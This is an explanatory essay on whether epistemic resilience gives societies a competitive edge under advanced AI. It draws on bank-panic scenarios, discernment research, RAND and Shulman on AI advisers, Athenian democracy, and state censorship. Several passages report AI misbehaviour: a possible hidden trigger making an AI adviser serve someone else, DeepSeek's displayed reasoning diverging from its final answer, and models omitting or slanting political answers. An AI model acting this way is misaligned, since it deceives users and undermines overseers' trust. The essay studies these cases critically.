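# Epistemic Resilience as a Competitive Advantage Between Societies Under Advanced AI

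## What the claim says and what it depends on

Epistemic resilience is a society's ability to keep forming accurate shared beliefs, and to correct false ones, when falsehoods pollute its information supply or adversaries attack it. Most writing on the subject treats this ability as a matter of safety, since a society that lacks it copes badly with pandemics, riots and financial crises. A more ambitious claim is that it gives a society a competitive advantage. AI systems now cheaply produce synthetic information (text, images, audio, video and conversation, whether true or false) in any quantity, and people use them to inform, persuade and deceive. According to the claim, societies that stay good at telling true from false under these conditions will grow faster than others, withstand shocks that cripple their rivals, and attract people and imitators.

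### A hypothetical bank panic

In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, who works on digital policy at the British think tank Demos, describes a case of the kind the claim covers. Hostile states provoke a run on the United Kingdom's banks, largely through information. They first slowly erode confidence in British financial institutions with troll posts, targeted disinformation and exaggerated reports that have some basis in fact. Small but real thefts from bank accounts then come to light. The attackers present them as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurances stop working. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, aided by deepfakes (AI-made fake video or audio of real people) of trusted financial figures. Customers all try to move their money at once, and the digital banking systems buckle. One bank needs emergency support from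 the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation of the collapse.

By the last stage, much of the alarming news is true. The apps have failed and a bank is in trouble, so a well-informed customer has as much reason to withdraw her money as a gullible one. Even at the start, a customer who knows a rumour is false may sensibly join the queue if she expects her neighbours to believe it. The definition of epistemic resilience includes the word "shared" because a country of shrewd individuals can still have a bank run if each of them doubts the others.

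The bank panic is one of four fictional scenarios written by 30 experts from industry, academia and government, whom Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together in September 2025. The others concerned a chemical attack that disinformation blames on a minority, a legal system full of corrupted digital records, and a foreign technology power that uses its control of infrastructure as leverage. Seger ties the steps of the bank panic to real events. In 2019, false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp, and customers withdrew money although the bank was solvent. The rumours had some basis in a falling share price. More recently, scammers' fake videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British money adviser, prompted one person to put £76,000 into a fund that did not exist. In neither case did a deepfake set off a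 bank run, and the Metro Bank rumours needed only a messaging app to spread. Seger adds that earlier exercises of this kind anticipated the communication failures of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is hard to judge how well such exercises predict events without knowing how many of their scenarios never happened.

The claim about competition comes from comparing two countries under the same attack. One loses its payment system for a week and a good deal of investment with it. In the other, people check the story with sources they trust and believe the central bank's denial, and business carries on. Over many attacks and many kinds of decision, the gap between the two should widen.

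### Epistemic security

Policy writers more often speak of epistemic security. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its working definition, under which a society is epistemically secure if it can dependably fend off threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. Epistemic security therefore protects processes such as journalism, research and everyday messaging, not an official list of correct beliefs.

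Seger and colleagues separate adversaries, who mislead people on purpose, from blunderers, who do it by accident or with good intentions. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (2022), an article by one of the team in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, gives the example of a vaccine researcher whose slightly alarmist remark in an interview sets off a campaign against vaccination. It also describes the team's worst case, "epistemic babble", in which information is plentiful but the public has lost all ability to tell what to rely on. Scarce attention and closed communities worsen the harm from both adversaries and blunderers, and newer technology makes individual sources harder to judge.

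A later paper, *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, changes what the claim has to show. Seger thinks the threshold, the level of epistemic security a society needs to handle the risks it faces, is rising. She does not argue that the present situation is especially dire or that the threats will get much worse. A society could therefore fall below the threshold even if its judgement stayed as good as it is today.

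Resilience is harder to observe than security policy because a society that nobody lies to may hold accurate beliefs without being resilient. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes some ways to measure it, including "correction latency" (the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic) and the resources people spend checking claims. The paper calls the total burden an "epistemic tax". Comparable figures for many countries would make the competitive claim much easier to test.

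### Whose judgement counts

"Society" here can mean the public, institutions or leaders, and their judgement may differ. The public's judgement shows in what ordinary people believe, share and act on. Newspapers, courts, scientific bodies and statistical offices exercise institutional judgement. Leaders may judge well or badly regardless of the other two. *Epistemic security*, a policy guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), lists decisions by citizens, institutions and governments separately.

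In the bank panic, the Treasury may know that the banks are sound, but the public no longer believes it. In Seger's account of the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, in northern England, the failure began with officials, who were slow to release information, and fabricated stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap. Better media lessons in schools would have helped only so much. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which concluded with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, is a purer case of institutional failure because no citizen could have checked it. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, uses the estimate to show how agencies that look independent can repeat the same few sources. He defines epistemic resilience as the ability of a collective to stay adaptive, exploratory and self-correcting, a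 definition that emphasizes institutions.

People within a country also differ in how well they tell true claims from false ones. In an exploratory analysis, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compared how much higher participants rated unfamiliar true claims than unfamiliar false ones on a seven-point scale. Without any briefing, the difference was 1.20 points for people who leaned Republican and 2.02 for people who leaned Democratic. The estimates are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but a difference like this between groups in one country is reason to be wary of national averages.

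The competitive claim depends heavily on whose judgement matters. Vaccination and bank deposits depend on millions of people, while a decision to go to war may depend on a dozen. The research group Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes from AI require improving everyone's judgement or that of the clearest thinkers. It also raises the possibility that elites keep very good judgement while everyone else lives with a distorted picture of the world.

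### Discernment and general scepticism

Researchers who study the public's judgement usually show people a mix of true and false items and ask which they believe. Discernment is how much more often a person believes the true items than the false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true items and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points. General scepticism means being less ready to believe any item, true or false, and is easy to mistake for better discernment.

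| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| More sceptical | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| More discerning | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Believes nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The sceptical person believes fewer falsehoods than before but is no better at telling them from truths. A study that tested only false items would record the same ten-point improvement for the sceptical person and the discerning one. This matters for every attempt to teach resilience, whether through media literacy (teaching people to judge sources, claims and media) or inoculation (warning people about a manipulation technique and showing them a weakened example before they meet the real thing).

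Whether extra scepticism does harm depends on how much of what people see is true. If 90 of every 100 items are true, a person who moves from the table's starting point to its sceptical row loses nine true beliefs and avoids one false one. If only 20 are true, she loses two true beliefs and avoids eight false ones. Enough AI-made falsehood could therefore make blanket distrust reasonable for an individual. That distrust would still be bad for the bank's depositors, because a public that believes nothing also disbelieves the central bank's accurate denial.

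*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports the trade-off in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common remedies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips lowered belief in falsehoods but also made people more doubtful of accurate information. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cautions that some of this scepticism may come from the design of the studies, for instance when they contain more false items than true ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips on specific visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them doubt authentic ones, so the added doubt is avoidable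 at least sometimes.

People are better at telling true news from false than the alarm suggests, at least under test conditions. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pools experiments on 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news that fact-checkers had already debunked, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. If most people can tell the difference when a researcher asks them to, societies may differ more in motivation or institutions than in skill. But these participants knew they were judging accuracy, and someone reading a family chat during a bank run is probably not doing that.

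### Five links

For good judgement to become a competitive advantage, five things have to hold:

1. AI makes false or manipulative information more damaging.
2. Societies differ in how well they cope with it, and the differences last.
3. Societies that cope better make better decisions.
4. Better decisions bring wealth, health or power.
5. The gain is large enough, and comes fast enough, to matter before rivals copy it.

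The claim depends on all five links holding, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, and treats the links as independent, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

The damage from false information can grow because more people believe falsehoods, or because the same amount of false belief does more harm in a more dangerous world, which is Seger's point about the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, counts harms from AI-generated media among the risks that now have robust empirical evidence. The evidence for risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. However, robust evidence that a harm exists does not show that it can hold back a country. Some of the damage can also happen without anyone lying. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper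 and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion and manipulation alongside cognitive offloading, in which people hand their thinking to AI and may lose the skill, and feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas people and AI systems draw on.

*Designing for Resilience* (Berk, 2025), written for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, offers some support for the idea that differences between societies last. It examines the institutions that France, Moldova, Spain and Sweden have built against information threats, and concludes that democracies struggle to copy one another's good practice unless it is technical or procedural. That would slow down imitators and keep gaps open. But it also complicates the claim, because a trait that others cannot copy spreads only if the societies that have it grow or outlast the rest. AI advisers, the systems that people and governments consult for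 facts, forecasts and recommendations, might close the gaps anyway by giving everyone the same help.

The link between accurate beliefs and good decisions is mostly unmeasured, though it looks obvious. According to GFMD's guide, distorted information leads to vaccine hesitancy, misallocated emergency resources and stalled climate action, which in turn lead to social and economic costs. These effects are plausible, but the guide does not quantify them, and a government can still ignore a well-informed public.

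The closest published argument to the competitive claim is *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from RAND, an American policy research institute. Jackson argues that nations that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still end up in a stronger position if they suffer fewer of its harms over time. His argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, and misinformation is only one of the harms he considers, which include accidents, hacking and lost jobs. Even if he is right that resilience to AI gives nations an advantage, judging information well could account for only a small part of it.

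The growth advantage, written *s*, is the difference between two societies' yearly growth rates. If *s* is half a percentage point, the faster-growing society is about 5% further ahead after ten years and about 28% after fifty. Diffusion, the spread of a technology or practice from the society that developed it to others, works against this lead. Selection between societies is the spread of a trait because the societies that have it grow, survive, attract people or get more imitators. Its speed depends on both the growth advantage and diffusion.

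There are three competing views of the claim. The first is that societies that judge information better will pull ahead because they lose less to error and panic. The second is that states that control information have the edge, because a government that decides what circulates can keep hostile falsehoods out while sending its own abroad. The third is that good judgement no longer gives societies a competitive advantage, since few countries today lose much ground for being wrong. People who hold the second view can accept that polluted information does great damage and that coping with it brings an advantage, but they count a censored public under well-informed leaders as coping. People who hold the third can accept that some societies reason better than others, but dispute that the rest ever suffer enough for reasoning worse to give the better reasoners an advantage.

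## The case that societies that judge information better will pull ahead

Advanced AI should bring large gains to any country that uses it well, but it will also bring fraud, accidents, panics and bad decisions that reduce those gains. A country that loses less to these problems could end up ahead of one that started earlier.

### The longer race

Jackson, who makes this argument about AI harms in general, divides the contest into a sprint to build advanced AI and a marathon in which countries put it to use and their gains compound over the years. He takes the distinction from Jeffrey Ding, another RAND author. The country that wins the sprint starts the marathon ahead, but it also carries the debts it took on to win. Jackson expects many "normal accidents" during the marathon. Charles Perrow, a scholar of technological disasters, used this term for failures that safety measures cannot rule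 out because the parts of a complex, tightly connected system interact in unforeseen ways. Jackson therefore thinks countries should aim for the largest net benefit over time, meaning gains minus harms.

He sketches four futures. AI brings large gains in all of them, and only the harms differ:

- Occasional small fires: incidents are mostly local and cheap, and the gains far exceed them.
- Bigger or more frequent fires: the gains still exceed the harms, but only modestly.
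- Wildfire: the harms cost slightly more than AI brings in, and countries often suffer from incidents that began elsewhere.
- Firestorm: the damage far exceeds the gains, though it stops short of global destruction.

Jackson compares the country that wins the race to AI with a runner-up that gets it later but suffers 5% lower costs from it, to show how the runner-up could do better in the long run. He assumes that neither country's costs change over time. In the scenarios with bigger fires, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the wildfire scenario, the winner's total losses keep growing while the runner-up makes a tiny gain each year, but this holds only if the harms exceed the gains by about 5% at most. Jackson uses the 5% to illustrate how small an edge might be enough, and it isn't based on measurements of real countries.

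How soon a follower can overtake a leader depends on how large AI's harms are relative to its gains, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI brings each country gains of 100 a year. The leader loses 90 a year to AI harms and keeps 10. The follower starts five years later, when the leader has accumulated 50, but its losses are 5% lower, at 85.5, so it keeps 14.5. It closes the gap by 4.5 a year and overtakes the leader's total about 16 years after the leader began. If the leader instead loses only 20 a year and the follower 19, the follower starts 400 behind and gains 1 a year on the leader, so it overtakes 405 years after the leader began.

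| Invented case (gains of 100 a year, follower starts five years late) | Leader keeps each year | Follower keeps each year | Follower overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms cost the leader 90 and the follower 85.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 16 years |
| The same, but the leader's harms also cost the follower 10 a year before it starts | 10 | 14.5 | 27 years |
| Harms cost the leader 50 and the follower 47.5 | 50 | 52.5 | 105 years |
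| Harms cost the leader 20 and the follower 19 | 80 | 81 | 405 years |

The argument therefore depends on how large the harms are. Jackson describes the incidents so far as fairly minor and says they have largely hurt the people and organisations that caused them, which puts the present closer to the last row than the first. He recommends resilience as a hedge against worse futures, without forecasting them. The spillover in the second row comes from a note to his paper, which argues that a follower that suffers from the leader's accidents before it has any AI gains of its own starts the long competition with a net loss.

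The example also leaves out returns on savings, so it understates the value of a head start. If both countries earned 5% a year on their savings, the follower in the first row would need about 25 years to overtake the leader, and at more than about 7.7% it would never catch up.

Bad information would cause only part of the harm. If it accounts for a tenth of the leader's annual losses of 90, a follower that cut only this part by 5% would save 0.45 a year and overtake after about 116 years. To save the full 4.5, it would have to halve its losses from bad information. But good judgement might reduce other harms as well. Jackson wants people to check what an AI system tells them before they act on it, and to check more carefully when the stakes are higher. He thinks doubt about striking images and recordings could act as a "circuit breaker" on fraud, because many frauds depend on victims accepting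 a fake quickly, but this works only if people doubt selectively. He also wants governments to investigate AI incidents credibly, because visible failures, such as the response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, damage the trust governments need in the next emergency.

### Better advice for governments

Jackson assumes the lower costs. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, described how a country might get them. He expects AI advisers to become far better than people at forecasting events and weighing evidence. He thinks the largest benefits may come in politics and policy, where beliefs tend to follow party or self-interest. On a question where the most reasonable estimate is 70%, one side may act as if it were 100% and the other as if it were zero, so an unbiased estimate would be very valuable to anyone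 who has to decide.

Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he thinks good advice could have prevented or shortened at almost every stage. Experts knew before 2020 that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next pandemic. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and argues that spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention would have been justified. (A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 trillion costs $100 billion a year on average.) In Wuhan, local officials may have played down the first cases to protect their careers. An adviser that Beijing trusted would have shown the national leadership what was at stake. It would also have protected the local officials, who could have said they followed its advice.

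In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its Covid test while preventing anyone else from testing. An AI adviser could have told the president how this would hurt his chances of re-election and which rule to override. It could also have pressed for challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and warned him where officials would delay them. Shulman estimates that European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices.

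In several of these episodes, somebody already had the right answer. Shulman says that the people who best understood the subject expected vaccines to arrive much faster than in the past. The adviser would mostly add credibility. A politician who pays for a vaccine that then fails looks foolish, while one who buys too little can usually avoid the blame. If everyone could see what a trusted adviser had recommended, ignoring the advice would become the risky choice. So the benefit depends more on whether leaders and voters believe the adviser than on how clever it is.

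Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that some social questions may have no knowable answer, that many people distrust even sources with excellent records, and that politics is about power. Shulman replied that some people forecast such questions better than others, so there is something to know. He added that leaders would need to trust only an adviser that their own side had built or checked, and could act on its advice without convincing everybody. He thinks that if even 5% of voters took honest advice seriously and switched parties because of it, the effect on elections would be enormous.

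It is harder to see why the public should trust any particular system. Someone who asks a company's chatbot how the government should regulate that company has good reason to doubt the answer. Shulman proposes that rival groups train their own systems to predict events accurately and then compare the results. If conservatives and progressives, or Americans and Chinese, got the same answer from systems they had built separately, even people who could not check the work would have some reason to trust it. He compares this to scientists of every religion agreeing about the age of the dinosaurs. He admits that buyers of an AI system cannot yet be sure it has no hidden trigger that would make it serve someone else, which makes the arrangement difficult between hostile countries.

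His optimism comes partly from the history of science. Powerful people had reasons to resist its findings, but its influence grew because anyone could see that its discoveries worked. His best guess is that AI "comes out hugely in favour of improved epistemology", meaning that people will largely agree on factual questions that have an answer. He is less sure than the quotation suggests, because he also thinks the combined effect of AI will be either much better or much worse than the present. Many people who follow politics closely want to hear that their side is right, and some may choose an AI that protects their beliefs. Regimes that tune their AI advisers for loyalty could also delude their own leaders.

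Shulman is mainly describing better government, which does not always give one country an advantage over another. If good advice had stopped the outbreak in Wuhan, every other country would have avoided the pandemic too, including those with poor judgement. But a government that ordered vaccines early would have kept most of the benefit. The competitive case is strongest for decisions like this, where the country that judges well is the one that gains.

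### Why a lead might grow

A lead in judging information is worth much less if rivals quickly close it, but Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives a reason to expect the lead to widen. People with good information and sound reasoning are better at recognising what would improve their thinking further, while people who reason badly are worse at noticing the problem, and anyone who benefits from their confusion will try to keep them confused. Forethought's example of self-reinforcing improvement is the Scientific Revolution. Its examples of self-reinforcing decline are cults that make members cut off friends and relatives who ask questions, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

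AI adds its own feedback loops. Text written by today's systems becomes training data for later ones, so both errors and accurate statements carry forward. Early systems also shape what users expect, and companies then build products to meet those expectations.

Loops like these have usually weakened in the past. Keeping a population deceived took willing helpers, and bigger deceptions created more opponents. When people lost trust in one source, they found new ways of checking. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both of these limits, because automated workers can replace reluctant helpers and information may change faster than people and institutions adapt. Some limits would remain, since even perfect tools cannot predict everything and people still run into facts that contradict what they have heard.

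If the argument is right, societies that start out only slightly different could end up far apart, which would support the part of the competitive claim about differences lasting. But Forethought is writing about humanity as a whole, and a gap between countries opens only if the feedback loops run separately inside each one. Schools, courts and newspapers are mostly national, but a model trained on text from many countries picks up the errors of all of them. Corrupted information could also hurt those who spread it. In Forethought's gloomier scenario, powerful companies and governments find it easy to distract the public, but their own AI systems learn from the same corrupted information.

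Forethought also suspects that the downward loop may be stronger than the upward one, because people can sink into closed AI-made bubbles before institutions or regulators respond. In its hopeful scenario, the gains come less from a runaway loop than from tools that happen to favour defence, such as hard-to-fake records of where a claim came from. A society might then pull ahead by staying about as sensible as it is now while others get worse.

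### Athens and its rivals

None of this has happened yet, so the best evidence that a society can win by handling knowledge well comes from history. Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece, argued in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008) that Athens outdid rival city-states because its democracy pooled what its citizens knew. His *Learning from Athens* treats classical Greece as something close to a controlled experiment. Between about 600 and 325 BC, there were roughly 1,000 city-states with similar resources and a largely shared culture, and their governments ranged from tyranny to mass participation. Failure could have severe consequences. At some point, enemies sacked between a quarter and a third of the better-documented cities, or expelled, enslaved or massacred their people.

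Athens came first on every measure Ober used, including public buildings, fame and how widely other cities accepted its money. Among the 200 or so cities whose constitutions historians know something about, tyrannies tended to do badly, but some democracies did much better than others. Ober therefore credits the particular design of Athenian democracy for its success. He finds that over three centuries of Athenian history, increases in participation came before increases in what the state could do.

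The Council of 500, which set the agenda for the citizens' Assembly and ran much of daily government, is central to his explanation. Its members were drawn from villages and neighbourhoods, probably by lot, and served for a year in ten teams of fifty. Each team mixed men from the coast, the farming interior and the city. In a village like Prasiai, which had about 700 free inhabitants and sent three men a year, everyone knew whose advice to trust on what, but little of that knowledge spread beyond the village. On the council, a man from Prasiai had to work with 47 strangers. He learned about pottery exports from one and olive growing from another, found out who was reliable, and took his new contacts home.

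In *Epistemic democracy in classical Athens*, Ober says that any system for pooling knowledge needs a "sorting device" to separate true from false and useful from irrelevant. In Athens, experienced citizens did the sorting, because they had learned whom to believe on which subject. His best-known example is the Persian invasion of 480 BC. The oracle at Delphi had promised the Athenians safety behind a "wooden wall", and official interpreters warned that they would lose a battle at sea. The politician Themistocles argued that the wall was the fleet, and the Assembly chose to fight. The Greeks won at Salamis. Although the dispute was about an oracle, Ober argues that Themistocles' reading won because the rowers in the crowd knew how good their ships were.

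The coinage law of 375 BC is closer to the modern problem. As David Runciman describes it in the London Review of Books, many Aegean traders had come to prefer Athenian silver coins, and forgers copied them. Merchants began to refuse payment for fear of fakes, and trade dried up. The Assembly appointed two official testers, one in the market and one at the port, and sellers had to accept any coin the testers passed as genuine. The testers returned foreign copies with enough silver to the buyer, who could still spend them, and destroyed coins of bronze or lead. The law dealt with general scepticism as much as with forgery, because its purpose was to get merchants to accept good coins again. It also relied on brutality, since the testers were slaves who faced fifty lashes if they did the job badly.

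Athens lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta in 404 BC, which is the obvious objection to using it as evidence. In 415 BC the Assembly had sent a huge expedition to Sicily, which ended in catastrophe. The historian Thucydides blamed that disaster on the Athenians' ignorance, and Ober accepts that it was a failure of knowledge. He replies that Athens recovered. The war and disease had killed at least half of its free men and it never regained its empire, but it redesigned its institutions, and by the 330s BC it was as rich as ever, with hundreds of warships and a building boom. This recovery fits the definition of resilience, which includes correcting mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that good judgement wins contests. Sparta was an oligarchy, and Macedon, which defeated Athens at Chaeronea in 338 BC and later ended its democracy, was a kingdom.

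Athens was also lucky to find silver in its own territory about 25 years after democracy arrived. Ober answers that what mattered was how Athens used the money. In 483 BC, the citizens gave up a payout of ten drachmas each to build the fleet that later won at Salamis. He also argues that resources alone do not make a state perform well, according to a 2009 review of *Democracy and Knowledge* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review. Runciman is unconvinced, because the Persian threat would have made anyone focus. He thinks it at least as likely that silver helped the democracy work as the other way round.

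The most damaging criticism comes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *Liberty was Born from Endless Meetings* (2010). He finds Ober's account of how the institutions worked persuasive but sees nothing that links them to the city's success. He argues that Ober's scores for democracy and prosperity are too rough, and that institutions changed too slowly, to show which caused which. Democracy may have been an inefficient luxury that Athens could afford because its silver and its position on the trade routes made it "the Dubai of Hellas". He would want to compare Athens with less democratic cities that had similar advantages, and with Athens itself after it lost its independence. He also doubts that the threat of destruction shaped the institutions, because a one-in-three chance of ruin over 500 years is less than 0.1% a year, which is very little pressure to produce something as intricate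 as the council.

Ober's history may not apply to modern countries. Somin (2009), in *Democracy and Political Knowledge in Ancient Athens*, agrees that Athens outperformed its rivals but attributes much of its success in overcoming ignorance to a small electorate and a government that did very little. Athens had about 30,000 adult male citizens, and women, slaves and resident foreigners had no vote. A council of neighbours cannot do the same job for 60 million people. AI might, since Forethought expects it to carry knowledge from specialist communities to whoever needs it. But the Athenian councillors also learned whom to trust by working together for a year, and people would need some other basis for trusting an AI adviser.

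## The case that states which control information have the edge

Athens relied on its citizens to judge what they heard, but a government can instead control what its citizens hear. If it stops hostile stories at the border, nobody inside has to recognise them as false. Cheap AI-made propaganda strengthens the case for control, because an open society has to sort through more of it, while a censor can try to keep it out.

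### Openness as a weakness

*Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), by Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell, makes this case about the United States. Goldsmith is a law professor at Harvard, and Russell was a British government official on loan there, not the AI researcher of the same name. They describe six American strengths that digital networks have turned into weaknesses. Free speech is the most relevant here, and the others include successful firms with secrets worth stealing and a legal system that restricts what the government can do.

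Goldsmith and Russell compare two leaks from 2016. In the first, Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the Democratic Party's governing body, and released them in daily instalments, which kept them in the American news. The US government could not stop the coverage. The second, the Panama Papers, was a set of files on offshore wealth, including material on Vladimir Putin that they consider far more damning. But Putin controlled how Russian media covered it, and they see little sign that the material caused political disruption.

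Being able to tell true from false would not have been enough to protect Americans from the stolen emails, which were mostly genuine. An American who could do this perfectly would have believed them and still been reacting to a selection that a foreign government made for its own purposes. Censorship can protect people from selective truths of this kind, but it also kept Russians from learning about their own rulers from the Panama Papers, which were genuine too.

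Dependence on digital systems, another of the six, makes a government hesitate to retaliate. In 2012, Iranian hackers disrupted American banks by flooding them with internet traffic, and the US government prepared to retaliate. According to James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, it dropped the plan after the Treasury secretary, Tim Geithner, warned that the banks could not withstand another round of attacks.

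Goldsmith and Russell admit they cannot measure these harms or weigh them against what the United States gains from digital networks. They show that openness does harm, but not that closed countries have an overall advantage. Among closed countries, they suspect that China is easier to influence than Russia because its domestic internet is livelier.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) explain in *Information Attacks on Democracies* why disinformation campaigns that help to stabilise Russia destabilise the United States. They distinguish common political knowledge, which is what nearly everyone accepts about how the system works and who the main actors are, from contested political knowledge, on which people disagree. A democracy thrives on arguments about taxes or schools, but it needs almost everyone to accept that elections are fair. An autocracy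 needs everyone to know who is in charge, but it benefits when nobody is sure which opposition groups are real or how much support they have.

A flood of contradictory stories makes Americans doubt their elections but makes it harder for Russians to organise against their government. Autocracies are instead in danger when people discover how many others share their anger, even if everything they learn is true.

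### Filters inside AI models

China has extended its control of information to AI. Companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before they launch it to the public. By November 2025, they had registered 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* by CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

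Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it.

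Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for the pattern behind the refusals by giving ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also resisted requests to mobilise people, even for peaceful events in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors leave up much harsh criticism but remove posts that might bring crowds together. Farrell and Schneier's account would predict this focus on crowds, since a crowd of any kind shows people how many others will turn out.

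A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, reports few outright refusals but many quieter changes. On sensitive topics, the model's displayed reasoning often differed from its final answer, which could leave out critical material or adopt the government's framing. Western models also leave things out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from the West, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from all three, mostly fitted to each provider's home audience.

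Chinese influence on AI also reaches other countries. Waight (2026) shows that media coordinated by the Chinese state enters the training data of models the state does not regulate and affects their answers. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, a report on research into Chinese media and AI, that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Waight thinks the effect so far has been indirect and possibly unintended. Even so, the second view predicts this one-way flow, in which a state blocks foreign material while its own material spreads abroad.

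All this makes the Chinese public hard to manipulate from outside, but no better at telling true from false. The filters select by topic rather than accuracy, so in a bank panic a censor could remove both a foreign deepfake of the central bank's governor and an accurate report that a bank was insolvent. The filters in AI models are also cruder than the system they come from. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refuse some criticism that has nothing to do with organising, and that the strictest models are not the hardest to trick.

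Censorship may depend less on blocking information than on people not looking for it. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with about 1,400 university students in Beijing between 2015 and 2017. Two-thirds of them got 18 months of free access to tools for getting around censorship. Of the students who got only the tools, fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news.

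Other students also received newsletters about foreign sites and small cash prizes for news quizzes during the first four months. Their time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and many kept reading after the prizes stopped. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that the newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely than unexposed students to know about protests in Hong Kong, and their trust in the government was 21.3% lower. They were also 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad, which matters if societies compete for talented people.

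Chen and Yang think the students had not been reading uncensored news because they underestimated its value, rather than because they feared punishment. Information passed between roommates, but not very far. They calculate that the system could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access, because few would use it and those who did would tell few others, so the government does not need a perfect filter. But the experiment also shows that the beliefs of people who did start reading changed easily. These people had not learned to resist foreign claims, and their loyalty depended partly on not seeing such claims.

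A filter is also of little use against bad news that people experience themselves. After a corruption scandal in 2022, depositors tried to get their money out of rural banks in Henan province. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) recounts how local officials reportedly turned the depositors' Covid health codes red so that they could not travel to protest. A red code could confine a person to their home. This could stop a crowd, but it could not convince anyone that the banks were sound, and it taught people that the codes were not really about health.

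### Leaders who know more than their public

In a stronger version of the second view, only the leaders need accurate beliefs. They keep good information for themselves and tell the public whatever serves the state. The Chinese government already runs opinion polls that only officials may read. A ruler with honest private polls and an AI adviser could in principle judge wars and pandemics well while everyone else remained badly misinformed.

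The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI favours states that control information. Etzioni's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy* (2026) summarises his argument that centralisation used to be expensive for dictatorships because they needed huge numbers of informants to watch everyone, and that AI makes it cheap. Harari has suggested that concentrating information in one place, a handicap for twentieth-century dictatorships, could become an advantage in this century.

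The best evidence that AI can strengthen an autocracy comes from a study of facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with police purchases and the software that AI firms registered. They found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they compared how areas responded to weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible.

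The purchases also helped the firms. Two years after winning its first contract of this kind, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. So unrest led to purchases, which suppressed later unrest and paid for further innovation. This challenges the old assumption that autocracy and new technology are incompatible.

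The study by Beraja and colleagues is weaker evidence about beliefs. Facial recognition finds people in a crowd, but a ruler cannot learn from it why the crowd gathered or whether a policy is working. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They also point out that democracies have similar feedback loops. For example, the American military research agency DARPA paid for work that led to the internet.

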